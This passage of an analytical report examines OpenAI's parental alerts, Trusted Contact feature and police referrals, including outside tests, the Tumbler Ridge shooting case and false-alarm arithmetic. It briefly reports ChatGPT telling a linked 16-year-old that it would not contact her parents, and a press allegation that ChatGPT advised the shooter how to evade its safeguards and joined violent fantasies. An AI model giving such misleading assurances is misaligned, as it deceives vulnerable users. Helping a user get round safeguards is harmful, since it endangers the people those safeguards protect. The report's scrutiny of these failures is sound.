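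### Would a direct handoff drive people away?

The main objection to a direct handoff is that people may stop confiding if a stranger can appear in the chat. Varadarajan's team asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The favourite reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

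People at higher risk were less keen on replies that offered resources or a human. The researchers scored each participant by subtracting the average rank of the three replies that offered resources or a human from the average rank of the three that kept the conversation going. Scores can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the participant preferred resources or a human. The average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

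A score of +0.07 means that the people in most danger had almost no preference on average, so it doesn't show that they opposed handoffs. It also can't show what they thought of a human joining the chat, because the score covered replies that only displayed a helpline as well. And they were ranking replies to an imagined message, not one they had sent in a crisis.

Participants' fear of consequences makes the objection more convincing than the rankings alone do. One in five had turned to AI partly out of that fear, and the sudden arrival of a professional is what they were avoiding. Fewer of them would probably leave if they were first asked for permission and told who would join and what that person was allowed to do.

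A company could test this by showing a helpline to every user who discloses suicidal thoughts, and also offering a random half of them a chat with a counsellor or help writing a first message. A week later, it would ask both groups whether they had told anyone. To detect an increase from 30% to 36%, it would need about 1,000 answers from each group. ChatGPT has enough users to reach that number quickly, but people who had stopped using it or had died would not answer. The company would therefore also need to compare how many people in each group left the chat as soon as they were offered help, and how many never mentioned suicide to the chatbot again.

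## When does an AI company alert someone outside the conversation?

Escalation can reveal a crisis even when the user would never have told anybody, because the company itself contacts someone. OpenAI runs two alert systems for ChatGPT users who may be in danger of harming themselves. One alerts a teenager's parent, and the other alerts a person an adult user has named. Both work only if people set them up before the crisis.

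The parental alerts came first, in September 2025, as part of a set of parental controls. *El lado siniestro de ChatGPT*, an editorial from the Spanish newspaper El País reprinted in La Nación, describes the controls as a response to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death.

### From a flagged message to a parent's phone

A parent and a teenager first have to link their accounts. Consumer Reports points out that parents need their own ChatGPT account to do this. Either person can send the invitation, but the other must accept it.

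From then on, OpenAI's software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. When it finds some, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out.

A warning can therefore get lost at two points. The classifier may fail to flag a message, or a reviewer may decide that a flagged message isn't serious enough. Because reviewers see only flagged messages, they can correct the classifier's false alarms but not its misses.

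OpenAI's help page for families, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, now lists three grounds for an alert: a serious self-harm concern, behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating, and the closure of the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. Reviewers check the first two before an alert goes out, but the process for closed accounts may differ.

OpenAI added the violence alerts in July 2026 and said, in a note on its original announcement, that they were not intended for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. The closure of an account triggers an alert, so a parent may hear nothing about violent conversations that don't lead to closure. Whether to tell the police about those conversations is a separate decision.

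OpenAI's alert to parents names the type of concern and may suggest sources of support. It doesn't include any of the conversation, and support staff won't give parents the transcript even if they ask. OpenAI tells parents that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some dangers.

### Trusted Contact

Sophie Rottenberg was 29, so a parental alert could not have covered her. OpenAI launched Trusted Contact for adults in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can name one person aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea), who has a week to accept. If that person declines, the user can ask someone else. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account, and either person can end the arrangement later.

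When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation. Reviewers then decide whether to send the notice, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. The notice says that the subject came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in. As with the parental alerts, it includes nothing from the chat.

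OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, promises users that no reviewer will see the conversation and nobody will be notified unless they have first been warned. This makes the system unusually open. A user who sees the warning might reach out to their trusted contact before ChatGPT does, which would probably be the best result the feature could have. But the warning also gives people who don't want to be stopped a reason to remove the contact or stop typing. OpenAI's guidance to parents describes no equivalent warning for teenagers.

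The one-hour target covers the review but not the time before someone reads the notice. If a user writes at about 12:30 a.m., as Luca Cella Walker did, and the reviewers finish an hour later, the notice may go unread until morning.

People in danger may not sign up, because they have to be willing to let someone know and to ask that person beforehand, which is hard for anyone who doesn't want to be a burden. Sophie hid how ill she was from her parents and her best friend, so it's hard to imagine her naming one of them that autumn. She might have done so a year earlier, when she was well. OpenAI recommends talking to the contact before sending the invitation, and that conversation could itself lead to early detection, because few people ask a friend to do this without saying why.

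Trusted Contact is available only on personal accounts. Students who use ChatGPT through a university account and employees who use it through a work account can't set up a trusted contact on those accounts.

### Who calls the emergency services?

For both parental alerts and Trusted Contact, OpenAI leaves contacting emergency services to the person who receives the alert. It tells parents to contact local emergency services if they believe their child faces an immediate threat, and gives trusted contacts similar advice. It also says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that contacts need not act as crisis responders.

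In September 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but it was considering doing so for teenagers in some cases. *Introducing parental controls* said the company was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services itself, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

Letting a relative decide whether to call emergency services has advantages. A mother may know that her son is at his girlfriend's flat and can go to him, as Sophie's parents went to her in December 2024. Many suicidal people also fear a visit from the police or a forced stay in hospital, and a relative may be able to help without either. But a trusted contact may live in another country or be asleep, and the notice contains very little information they could pass on to an ambulance service.

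How much a short notice helps depends on what the recipient already knows. In December, Sophie convinced her parents that her suicidal thoughts had passed. They would have learned from a notice in January that she was still having them, and might have acted differently, but they would not have learned that she had made a plan.

### Other ways to bring in an adult

OpenAI's alerts are one of several approaches. Anthropic's banner in Claude's app refers users to help without informing their family or friends. Character.AI restricted access for users under 18 in October 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms Among Minors, Prompting Industry Response* (2025). Keeping teenagers out removes the need to alert their parents about what they write there, but they can take the same troubles to another chatbot.

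Some smaller products respond much more forcefully. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers and found that explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A phone call is harder to miss than an email. Calling a parent probably suits a mental health app better than one used mostly for homework, since users of a mental health app have some reason to expect it.

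Schools have used software such as Gaggle for years to scan what pupils write in their school accounts and alert staff to signs of self-harm. A school counsellor is likely to know better than most parents how to respond, and may be a safer person to tell if the trouble is at home. But this software doesn't scan what a pupil tells ChatGPT on her own phone and account.

### Two alerts in 450 prompts

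Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published the fullest outside test of OpenAI's parental alerts on 7 October 2026. The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* covers more than 4,000 prompts, which testers ran before and after OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers that August. The Institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies that it evaluates, as ABC News notes in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

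Most of those prompts tested other things, such as homework help and how ChatGPT talks about itself. The evidence on alerts comes from three sets of conversations, all on accounts that testers had linked to a parent's account.

| Test | Accounts | Length | Alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | One, age 13 | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of them warranting a crisis resource | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
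| After the launch | One, age 13 | 450 prompts, 251 of them warranting a crisis resource | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the subject |
| New accounts | More than a dozen, ages 13 to 17 | Single conversations of up to an hour | 0 | None arrived |

Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline.

The result in the second row made headlines, including Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Two alerts from 450 prompts can't be read as a detection rate of less than half a percent, because the prompts all came from one supposed teenager, and a system that sent a parent 251 alerts about the same child would be useless. Many of the prompts also concerned conditions for which OpenAI promises no alert, such as psychosis.

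A better test is whether the parent would have found out, and by that test the system worked for both subjects, and faster than it had in the summer. According to this account, one alert was about suicide or self-harm and the other was about disordered eating, and each arrived within an hour. The disordered eating alert came on 11 September, the day after OpenAI introduced alerts on that subject.

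The alert system still had serious faults. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or several days old. OpenAI also sent no further alerts when the testers kept writing about suicide and eating disorders, so a parent who talked to their child after the first alert and thought the matter was settled would not have been told otherwise.

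### The accounts that produced no alerts

The new accounts are a more serious problem for OpenAI. Testers posed as four girls: a 14-year-old who asked for help planning her suicide, a 13-year-old who was hurting herself, and two older girls with eating disorders. Their conversations with ChatGPT lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges, but no parent received any notification.

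OpenAI objected that the testers had not waited long enough. It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, then updated its help page to mention a delay. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, OpenAI said that most of the testing might have begun and ended before the controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate." A representative quoted by Tech Times UK said the company uses the time to confirm the parent's identity, since linking a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

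The objection is reasonable for some of the new accounts, but it can't explain all the results. The Institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its conclusion. The objection also doesn't apply to the account that had been in use for weeks before the launch, where one alert took three days.

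The strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, which the Institute didn't publish. If each such conversation has a chance *p* of triggering an alert, the chance of getting none from *n* separate accounts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If four accounts had passed the mark, that chance stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 53%, so the result would be compatible with a system that catches half of these cases. With twelve accounts, the limit falls to about 22%. Repeating the test on accounts linked for a full day would settle much of this argument with little effort.

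The Institute also concludes that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but the tests can't separate the effect of history from other differences between the accounts. The long-running accounts had sent hundreds of prompts, which gave the classifier many more chances to flag something. They were also paid accounts, while the new ones were free. If the Institute is right, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework and discloses a crisis for the first time might get no more protection than a new user, which would be an alarming flaw in the design.

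During the tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although her account was linked to a parent's. This finding doesn't depend on the dispute about linking. ChatGPT's statement may be literally true, because OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to contact anyone, but a teenager is unlikely to understand it that way. She might say more because of the promise, then learn from her mother that the company had sent an alert.

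### El País and the boy called Mario

El País ran a smaller test in 2025 with three fictional teenagers. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (2025) describes one of them, a 15-year-old called Mario, who talked to ChatGPT for several hours, showed signs of an eating disorder and finally wrote that he was going to say goodbye to this world. His "parents" had received no alert by the end of the conversation, and ChatGPT had given him detailed advice that could have helped him to harm himself.

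Mario's case is weaker evidence about alerts than it sounds. Alerts about eating disorders did not exist until September 2026, so the system did not cover most of what he disclosed. If the goodbye was his first clear sign of suicidal intent, no reviewer could have acted on it before the conversation ended. An expert quoted in the article complained that human review could take hours. The harmful advice is the worse failure, because delays in linking accounts or reviewing messages cannot excuse it.

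### What staged conversations can miss

Journalists and charities pose as teenagers to test alerts because they can't wait until a real teenager is in danger. Alerts may work better or worse in real use than in these tests. A tester with an hour and a script tends to state the danger plainly, whereas a real teenager may hint at it once, between questions about chemistry. Software that misses the plain statement may well miss the hint too.

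However, the software might do better with real users. OpenAI could draw on months of their earlier conversations or a sudden change in how they write, neither of which is available for a new test account. Reviewers might also suspect that a test conversation is staged, especially when one 13-year-old appears to have a dozen psychiatric conditions. OpenAI hasn't said that its reviewers suspected this.

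The Institute and OpenAI also disagree about helplines, which shows how far results from staged and real conversations can diverge. When the Institute sent prompts about suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies named a helpline before the launch and 77% did after it. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its larger-scale data showed an increase in helplines displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both could be right, because the Institute sent the same prompts twice, while real teenagers may have written about different things in September than in July. OpenAI's count would also rise if ChatGPT showed helplines to more people who didn't need them.

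Staged tests also can't show what happens after a real alert, because the "parent" who receives it is the tester's colleague. Whether a real parent reads the message, believes it and manages to talk to their child is at least as important as whether it arrives within the hour.

### Teenagers whom the alerts can't reach

Even perfect detection can't lead to a parental alert if a teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 teenagers tell ChatGPT about a suicidal crisis. If 20% have linked accounts and 80% of those use them for such conversations, an alert is possible for 160 teenagers. If the software and reviewers catch half of these cases, 80 parents receive an alert. Either perfect detection or doubling the share of linked accounts to 40% without improving detection would raise that number to 160.

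The families who link accounts may be the ones who need alerts least. The parent and the teenager both have to agree, which is easier if they already get on and talk. Torney and Radesky, who work on Common Sense Media's assessments, wrote that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. A teenager can also unlink at any time. Unlinking is itself a sign that something may be wrong, and OpenAI tells the parent when it happens, but alerts for that account then stop.

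Opening a second account is easier still, because a new user can give a false age. OpenAI tries to catch this by predicting age from how people use ChatGPT. The Institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts, in which they mentioned middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that it relies on several signals and may need up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short. Even a correct prediction would not have produced an alert, because OpenAI still wouldn't have known who the teenager's parents were.

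Sometimes the linked parent is the wrong person to tell. One of the girls the Institute invented for its tests lived with an abusive father, and a test message said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so there is no second adult to alert. Reviewers who believed such a message would have to choose between alerting a man who might hurt her and telling nobody. Trusted Contact handles this better because the user picks the person, but nobody under 18 can use it.

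### The numbers that OpenAI hasn't published

In August 2026, Torney and Radesky asked how many accounts were linked, how long alerts took to arrive, and how often the system failed to send an alert it should have sent. By October, according to the Institute, OpenAI had still published no safety data on individual features that would let a parent or school check its claims. In its announcements and help pages for Trusted Contact, OpenAI also doesn't say how many adults have named someone, how many of those people accepted, or how many notices have gone out.

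OpenAI could calculate all of these from its own records except the rate of missed alerts, because it can't count dangers it failed to notice. It could estimate that rate by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations the classifier had not flagged, though this would mean reading the private messages of people who had given no cause for concern.

Measuring outcomes would take more work, because OpenAI would have to ask the people it alerted. In a short survey a week after each notice, it could ask whether they had reached the person, whether the danger was real, and whether they had already known about it. Whether they already knew matters most for early detection. If most parents did, the alerts would mainly remind them of a danger they were trying to manage, but if most had no idea, even a small number of alerts could reveal crises that families like Adam Raine's would otherwise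 have discovered too late.

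## Why were the police not told before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

OpenAI alerts parents and trusted contacts mainly when a user may harm themselves. When a user seems likely to hurt someone else, the company can tell the police. In June 2025 it considered reporting a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, to the police, but decided not to. On 10 February 2026 that user, an 18-year-old, shot dead two members of her family at home and five children and an educator at a secondary school. She also injured about 25 other people, and killed herself after the shootings.

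In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees read the flagged chats and argued about what to do, so the decision not to warn anyone is unusually well documented. Adam Raine's family allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages, but there is no public evidence that anyone at the company read them.

### The decision in June 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing people who spoke to the newspaper, reports that the user described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days that June. An automated system flagged the chats, and about a dozen employees debated them. Some thought the chats pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders chose not to, and OpenAI closed the account.

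Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's review of the user's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. According to O'Leary (2026), reviewers banned the account for breaking OpenAI's rules but did not refer it to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning". A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI also weighs users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

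A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if they are likely to do so soon. OpenAI may well have been right that nothing was imminent in June, because the attack came eight months later. A threshold like this can catch someone about to act, but it is badly suited to early detection because it leaves out people who are months from acting.

OpenAI has not published the chats, so outsiders can't judge how credible the threat looked. The company first said it had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities" (Newsday, 2026). A lawsuit described in *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Michigan Public, 2026) says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning." Neither label shows whether the user had made a real plan.

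According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the American magazine Mother Jones later reported that OpenAI closed the account because the user had sought advice about mass killings at a famous, real shopping mall. Mother Jones did not disclose its sources, and its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press' requests for comment.

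If the article is right, the chats were more specific than OpenAI's public statements suggested, but a warning based on them would have pointed to the wrong place. The warning could still have been useful, because police don't need to know the target to question someone or find out whether they have access to guns.

### The account OpenAI missed

After OpenAI closed the shooter's ChatGPT account, she used a second one, and the company's system for catching banned users who return failed to stop her. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

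Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT, on the second account, advised her how to get round its safeguards. The magazine alleged in another article that the chatbot engaged in graphic violent fantasies with her in the months before the attack. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises that article.

If these reports are accurate, OpenAI had a later chance to notice the danger, much closer to the shooting, though it is unclear whether its classifier flagged anything on the second account. A lower threshold for calling the police could have changed what happened after employees saw the warning signs on the first account. It would not have helped with the second account, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have looked at it until after the shooting.

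A ban without a report may make a dangerous person harder to notice, because the company can no longer monitor them and they can continue elsewhere. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones (2026) that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk, though the source was guessing at OpenAI's motive from outside. OpenAI could hardly have let the user continue, but it could have told the police as well as closing the account.

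### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disclosed the ban ten days after the shooting. Canadian ministers met its leaders on 24 February, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said afterwards that they had offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

| | June 2025 | Under the letter of February 2026 |
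|---|---|---|
| Test for telling the police | Credible and imminent planning | Credible and imminent risk, with more flexible criteria |
| Target, means and timing of an attack | Apparently expected to appear in the chat | May be missing from the chat |
| People who assess the case | OpenAI's reviewers and, in this case, its leaders | Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases |
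| Contact with Canadian police | No dedicated contact | A direct contact, which OpenAI promised to set up |
| Result for this account | Ban only | Referral to the police, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI also promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to periodically review how sensitive its automated systems are to signs of violence. By April it had set up the direct contact with Canadian police, according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026).

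OpenAI may have made some of these changes before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had started working with outside experts "several months ago" and had changed its referral rules over the past several months, but gave no exact dates. If the looser criteria were in force by early February, OpenAI could have used them to recheck accounts it had banned earlier. By its own assessment, it would then have referred the shooter's account to the police.

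The new test is also vague. Reviewers still look for a risk of imminent violence, and "more flexible" could mean a small change or a large one. When OpenAI said it would now refer the account, it already knew what the user had gone on to do. A fairer check would mix the June chats with chats from banned users who never hurt anyone, and give them all to reviewers who had never heard of the case.

Looser criteria can only help with accounts that OpenAI notices. OpenAI says it learned of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University before it found an account it believed belonged to the suspect. His chats had reportedly included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court.

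Violent talk may also go unnoticed on chatbot accounts that employers provide. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an AI industry source told Mother Jones that companies often can't see violent conversations on them. A threat assessment specialist described to the magazine half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence at work.

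In an April 2026 letter to the people of Tumbler Ridge, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the account it banned in June. Turki reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

### What the police and others already knew

Local police had gone to the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Authorities said she had been in custody under British Columbia's Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Mother Jones reports that she had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment, and had dropped out of school several years before the attack. In 2023 police went to the house after she started a fire while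 on hallucinogenic mushrooms.

The police later returned the guns they had taken. According to the authorities, she used different ones in the attack.

She had also made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting and posted online pictures of herself at a gun range. Specialists in preventing attacks call it "leakage" when people reveal violent intentions beforehand. Other people could see her posts, unlike what she told ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether any of them told the police.

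In October 2026 American authorities arrested a 30-year-old woman from Washington state on a charge of conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. According to *U.S. resident charged with helping coordinate Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Joveski, 2026), officials allege that she exchanged thousands of messages with the shooter before the attack, encouraged it and tried to livestream it. If the allegations are true, the shooter told a person as well as a chatbot what she intended, but that person wanted the attack to happen. It would then be hard to argue that ChatGPT replaced a conversation that might have led to help.

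### Would a report have changed the outcome?

The argument that a chance was missed is that OpenAI held information of a kind that police may not have had. The known police visits were about the shooter's mental health, and someone who describes shooting other people calls for a different response from someone who seems to be a danger mainly to herself. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, a post for a Canadian legal clinic, argues that OpenAI detected behaviour that preceded a mass killing and chose not to report it. She blames the lack of a law that would have taken that choice away from the company, though she says such disasters rarely have a single cause.

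OpenAI's reviewers probably didn't know about the fire, the hospital stays or the guns, and the police didn't know about the chats. Threat assessment teams, which include people with mental health and police experience, exist to combine such information. They gather what schools, relatives and others have noticed, then decide how to step in. OpenAI's new experts can't do this alone, because they may know nothing about a user except what she has typed. An officer who received the same chats could have looked up the earlier visits and found much more cause for alarm.

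A report to the police might have helped most concretely by prompting them to look for guns. They had already removed guns from the shooter's home once, which would have been a good reason to check it again. She took two guns from the home on the day of the attack, according to a press report reposted by Edelson, the law firm for some of the families suing OpenAI. But it isn't public whether those two guns were there in the summer of 2025, or whether the police would have had legal grounds to take them.

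There are also good reasons to doubt that a report would have prevented the attack. Police visits, forced hospital treatment and the removal of guns are about the most a tip was likely to lead to, and the shooter had already been through all of them. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that police have often failed to respond appropriately to reports. Eight months is also a long time for officers to stay worried about someone who has committed no new offence.

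Police records could show how seriously the local force already took her. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) reports that news organisations went to court for these records and obtained hundreds of heavily redacted pages. The headline of Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* suggests that the documents contain relevant details. It matters whether police knew of this obsession before the attack.

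OpenAI probably should have told the police, and Altman came close to accepting this in his apology. A report would have given them a reason to look again at someone with a worrying history, with little downside. Nobody can usefully estimate the chance that it would have saved lives.

### How many other accounts looked the same?

This judgement relies partly on hindsight. As with the chat logs of people who died by suicide, nobody hears about the users who wrote similar things but neither came to harm nor harmed anyone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people also talk about violence in fiction, history and politics. A novelist writing about a school shooting might describe gun violence to ChatGPT for several days.

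OpenAI has not said how many accounts it banned for violent content in June 2025, or how many of them its staff debated. If a dozen employees debated only a few accounts a year, the company could have reported them all without much harm, but if thousands looked equally worrying, reporting them all would have sent police to the homes of many harmless people. The length of the debate is weak evidence that this account stood out.

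OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is a little over two a day, or roughly one for every six million weekly users. So even under the looser criteria, OpenAI seems to find few accounts that it thinks the police should see. This weakens the argument that the shooter's account was lost among many others like it. However, reviewers can only refer what they have read, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

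OpenAI did not break down the more than 200 referrals by country or type of threat. It also gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the new rules made. The company's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, but governments sent those to OpenAI, and they are not warnings it sent to police.

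Even less is public about Anthropic's referrals to police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa says Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral.

No public figures show what police did with any of OpenAI's referrals. OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. As with the alerts to parents, a count of referrals won't show whether they were useful. To find out, OpenAI would also have to ask the police whether they found a weapon or a plan, or concluded that the user had only been writing a story.

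## What would wider alerts cost in false alarms and lost trust?

AI companies could respond to the deaths of Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge by alerting people more often. OpenAI could lower the threshold at which its software flags a message, send alerts about users who never named a contact, or call the police sooner. Any of these changes would catch some people whom the present system misses, but would also raise alarms about people in no danger and might lead people in real danger to keep quiet.

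### Why most alarms could be wrong

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which implies a base rate (the share of users an alarm should flag) of 1,500 per million. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 95% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Per million users, it would raise 1,425 correct alarms and 9,985 false ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, would be about 12%.

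Catching more of the people in danger would barely raise the classifier's positive predictive value. If it caught all 1,500 but still wrongly flagged 1% of the other 998,500 users, only 13% of the people it flagged would be in danger. Wrongly flagging fewer users would raise the value much more.

| Other users wrongly flagged | Correct alarms per million users | False alarms per million users | Positive predictive value | Alarms a week among 1.2 billion users |
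|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% | 13.7 million |
| 0.1% | 1,425 | 999 | 59% | 2.9 million |
| 0.01% | 1,425 | 100 | 93% | 1.8 million |

In practice, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would also lower the 95%. Software that scores every message also has many chances to be wrong about the same person. If someone in no danger sends 100 messages a week, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is about 1%.

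Whether a positive predictive value of 12% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. At that rate, there are about seven false alarms for every correct one, so a correct alarm has to do at least seven times as much good, on average, as a false one does harm. A message asking a friend to check in could easily meet that standard, but a police visit might not.

### Error rates from real conversations

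OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their detection software makes mistakes, but there seem to be no published error rates for the classifiers behind ChatGPT's alerts. The most useful public figures may come from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without knowing how software had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used as a judge had flagged all six and five of the other 594, so 55% of its flags were correct.

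Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Six cases are also too few to show how often the judge misses people. The 95% confidence interval for the share it catches is 54% to 100%.

Ash's base rate of 1% was nearly seven times OpenAI's 0.15%, as one might expect from an app for talking about mental health. If the judge caught everyone in danger on ChatGPT and wrongly flagged others at the same rate as on Ash (0.84%), only about 15% of its flags would be right. The true share could be higher, because a request for a recipe is less likely to be wrongly flagged than a description of depression. It could also be lower, because Ash's error rate is per conversation and many people have several conversations a week.

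Ash also runs a separate safety classifier. In a wider audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians found 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed, though the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge, and the classifier missed messages written only in that code. A lower threshold might not have caught those messages either.

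Schools have more experience of acting on such alarms. Gaggle, which monitors pupils' school accounts, alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 triggered by homework, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025). These figures show how much of the staff's time went on false alarms, but not how accurate Gaggle's suicide alerts are, because it looks for much more than suicide risk. When the district introduced the software, its superintendent said insufficient training had left staff unprepared and overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

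### Can software predict who will die?

An alarm is correct if the person is having suicidal thoughts or making plans, whether or not they would have died without it. Attempts to predict suicide have a poor record. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of software designed to predict suicide or self-harm needing hospital treatment, mostly from health records. Positive predictive values, the share of flagged people who went on to have one of these outcomes, ranged from 6% to 17%, and the software did no better than older risk questionnaires.

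The base rate is again the main obstacle. Spittal and colleagues imagined software ten times as likely to give a high-risk label to someone who would die by suicide within a year as to someone who wouldn't. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, only 0.1% of people given that label would die by suicide within the year. Among patients discharged from hospital after self-harm, 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, the figure would be 17%.

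Chat logs may contain more recent and direct evidence than health records, but McHugh and colleagues found that outside psychiatric settings, only 0.3% of people who expressed suicidal ideation later died by suicide. At that rate, about four of the 1,425 people correctly flagged would die by suicide. The true number is probably higher, because OpenAI's estimate covers planning and intent, and the few studies of suicide plans found a stronger link with later suicide than studies of suicidal thoughts in general did.

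An alert can still help someone who would have survived without it, by preventing an attempt or shortening a miserable few months. Poor prediction is therefore a weak argument against asking a friend to call them, but a much stronger one against taking them to hospital by force. Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of everyone who has been in hospital after self-harm and offering them all aftercare, instead of using software to choose who gets it.

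### How many people would have to read the alarms?

Human reviewers can remove many false alarms before anyone outside the company hears of them. If they passed on 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, the 11,410 alarms per million users in the first example would fall to about 1,280 correct ones and 500 false ones. That would raise the positive predictive value from 12% to 72%, but the reviewers would wrongly dismiss alarms about roughly 140 people in danger.

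Checking alarms across all of ChatGPT would take thousands of reviewers. If a review takes ten minutes and each reviewer spends 30 hours a week reading, one person can check 180 alarms a week. OpenAI would then need about 76,000 reviewers for 13.7 million alarms a week, or about 16,000 if the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other users. Even with no false alarms, it would need 9,500 reviewers for the 1.7 million correct ones.

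These figures assume that alarms arrive evenly through the day and night. OpenAI would need extra staff for busy periods to finish each review within an hour. It could reduce the work by not starting a new review every week for a user its staff already know about.

OpenAI can probably manage with a small team today because few users have set up alerts. If 1% of users had set them up, the first example would require about 760 reviewers.

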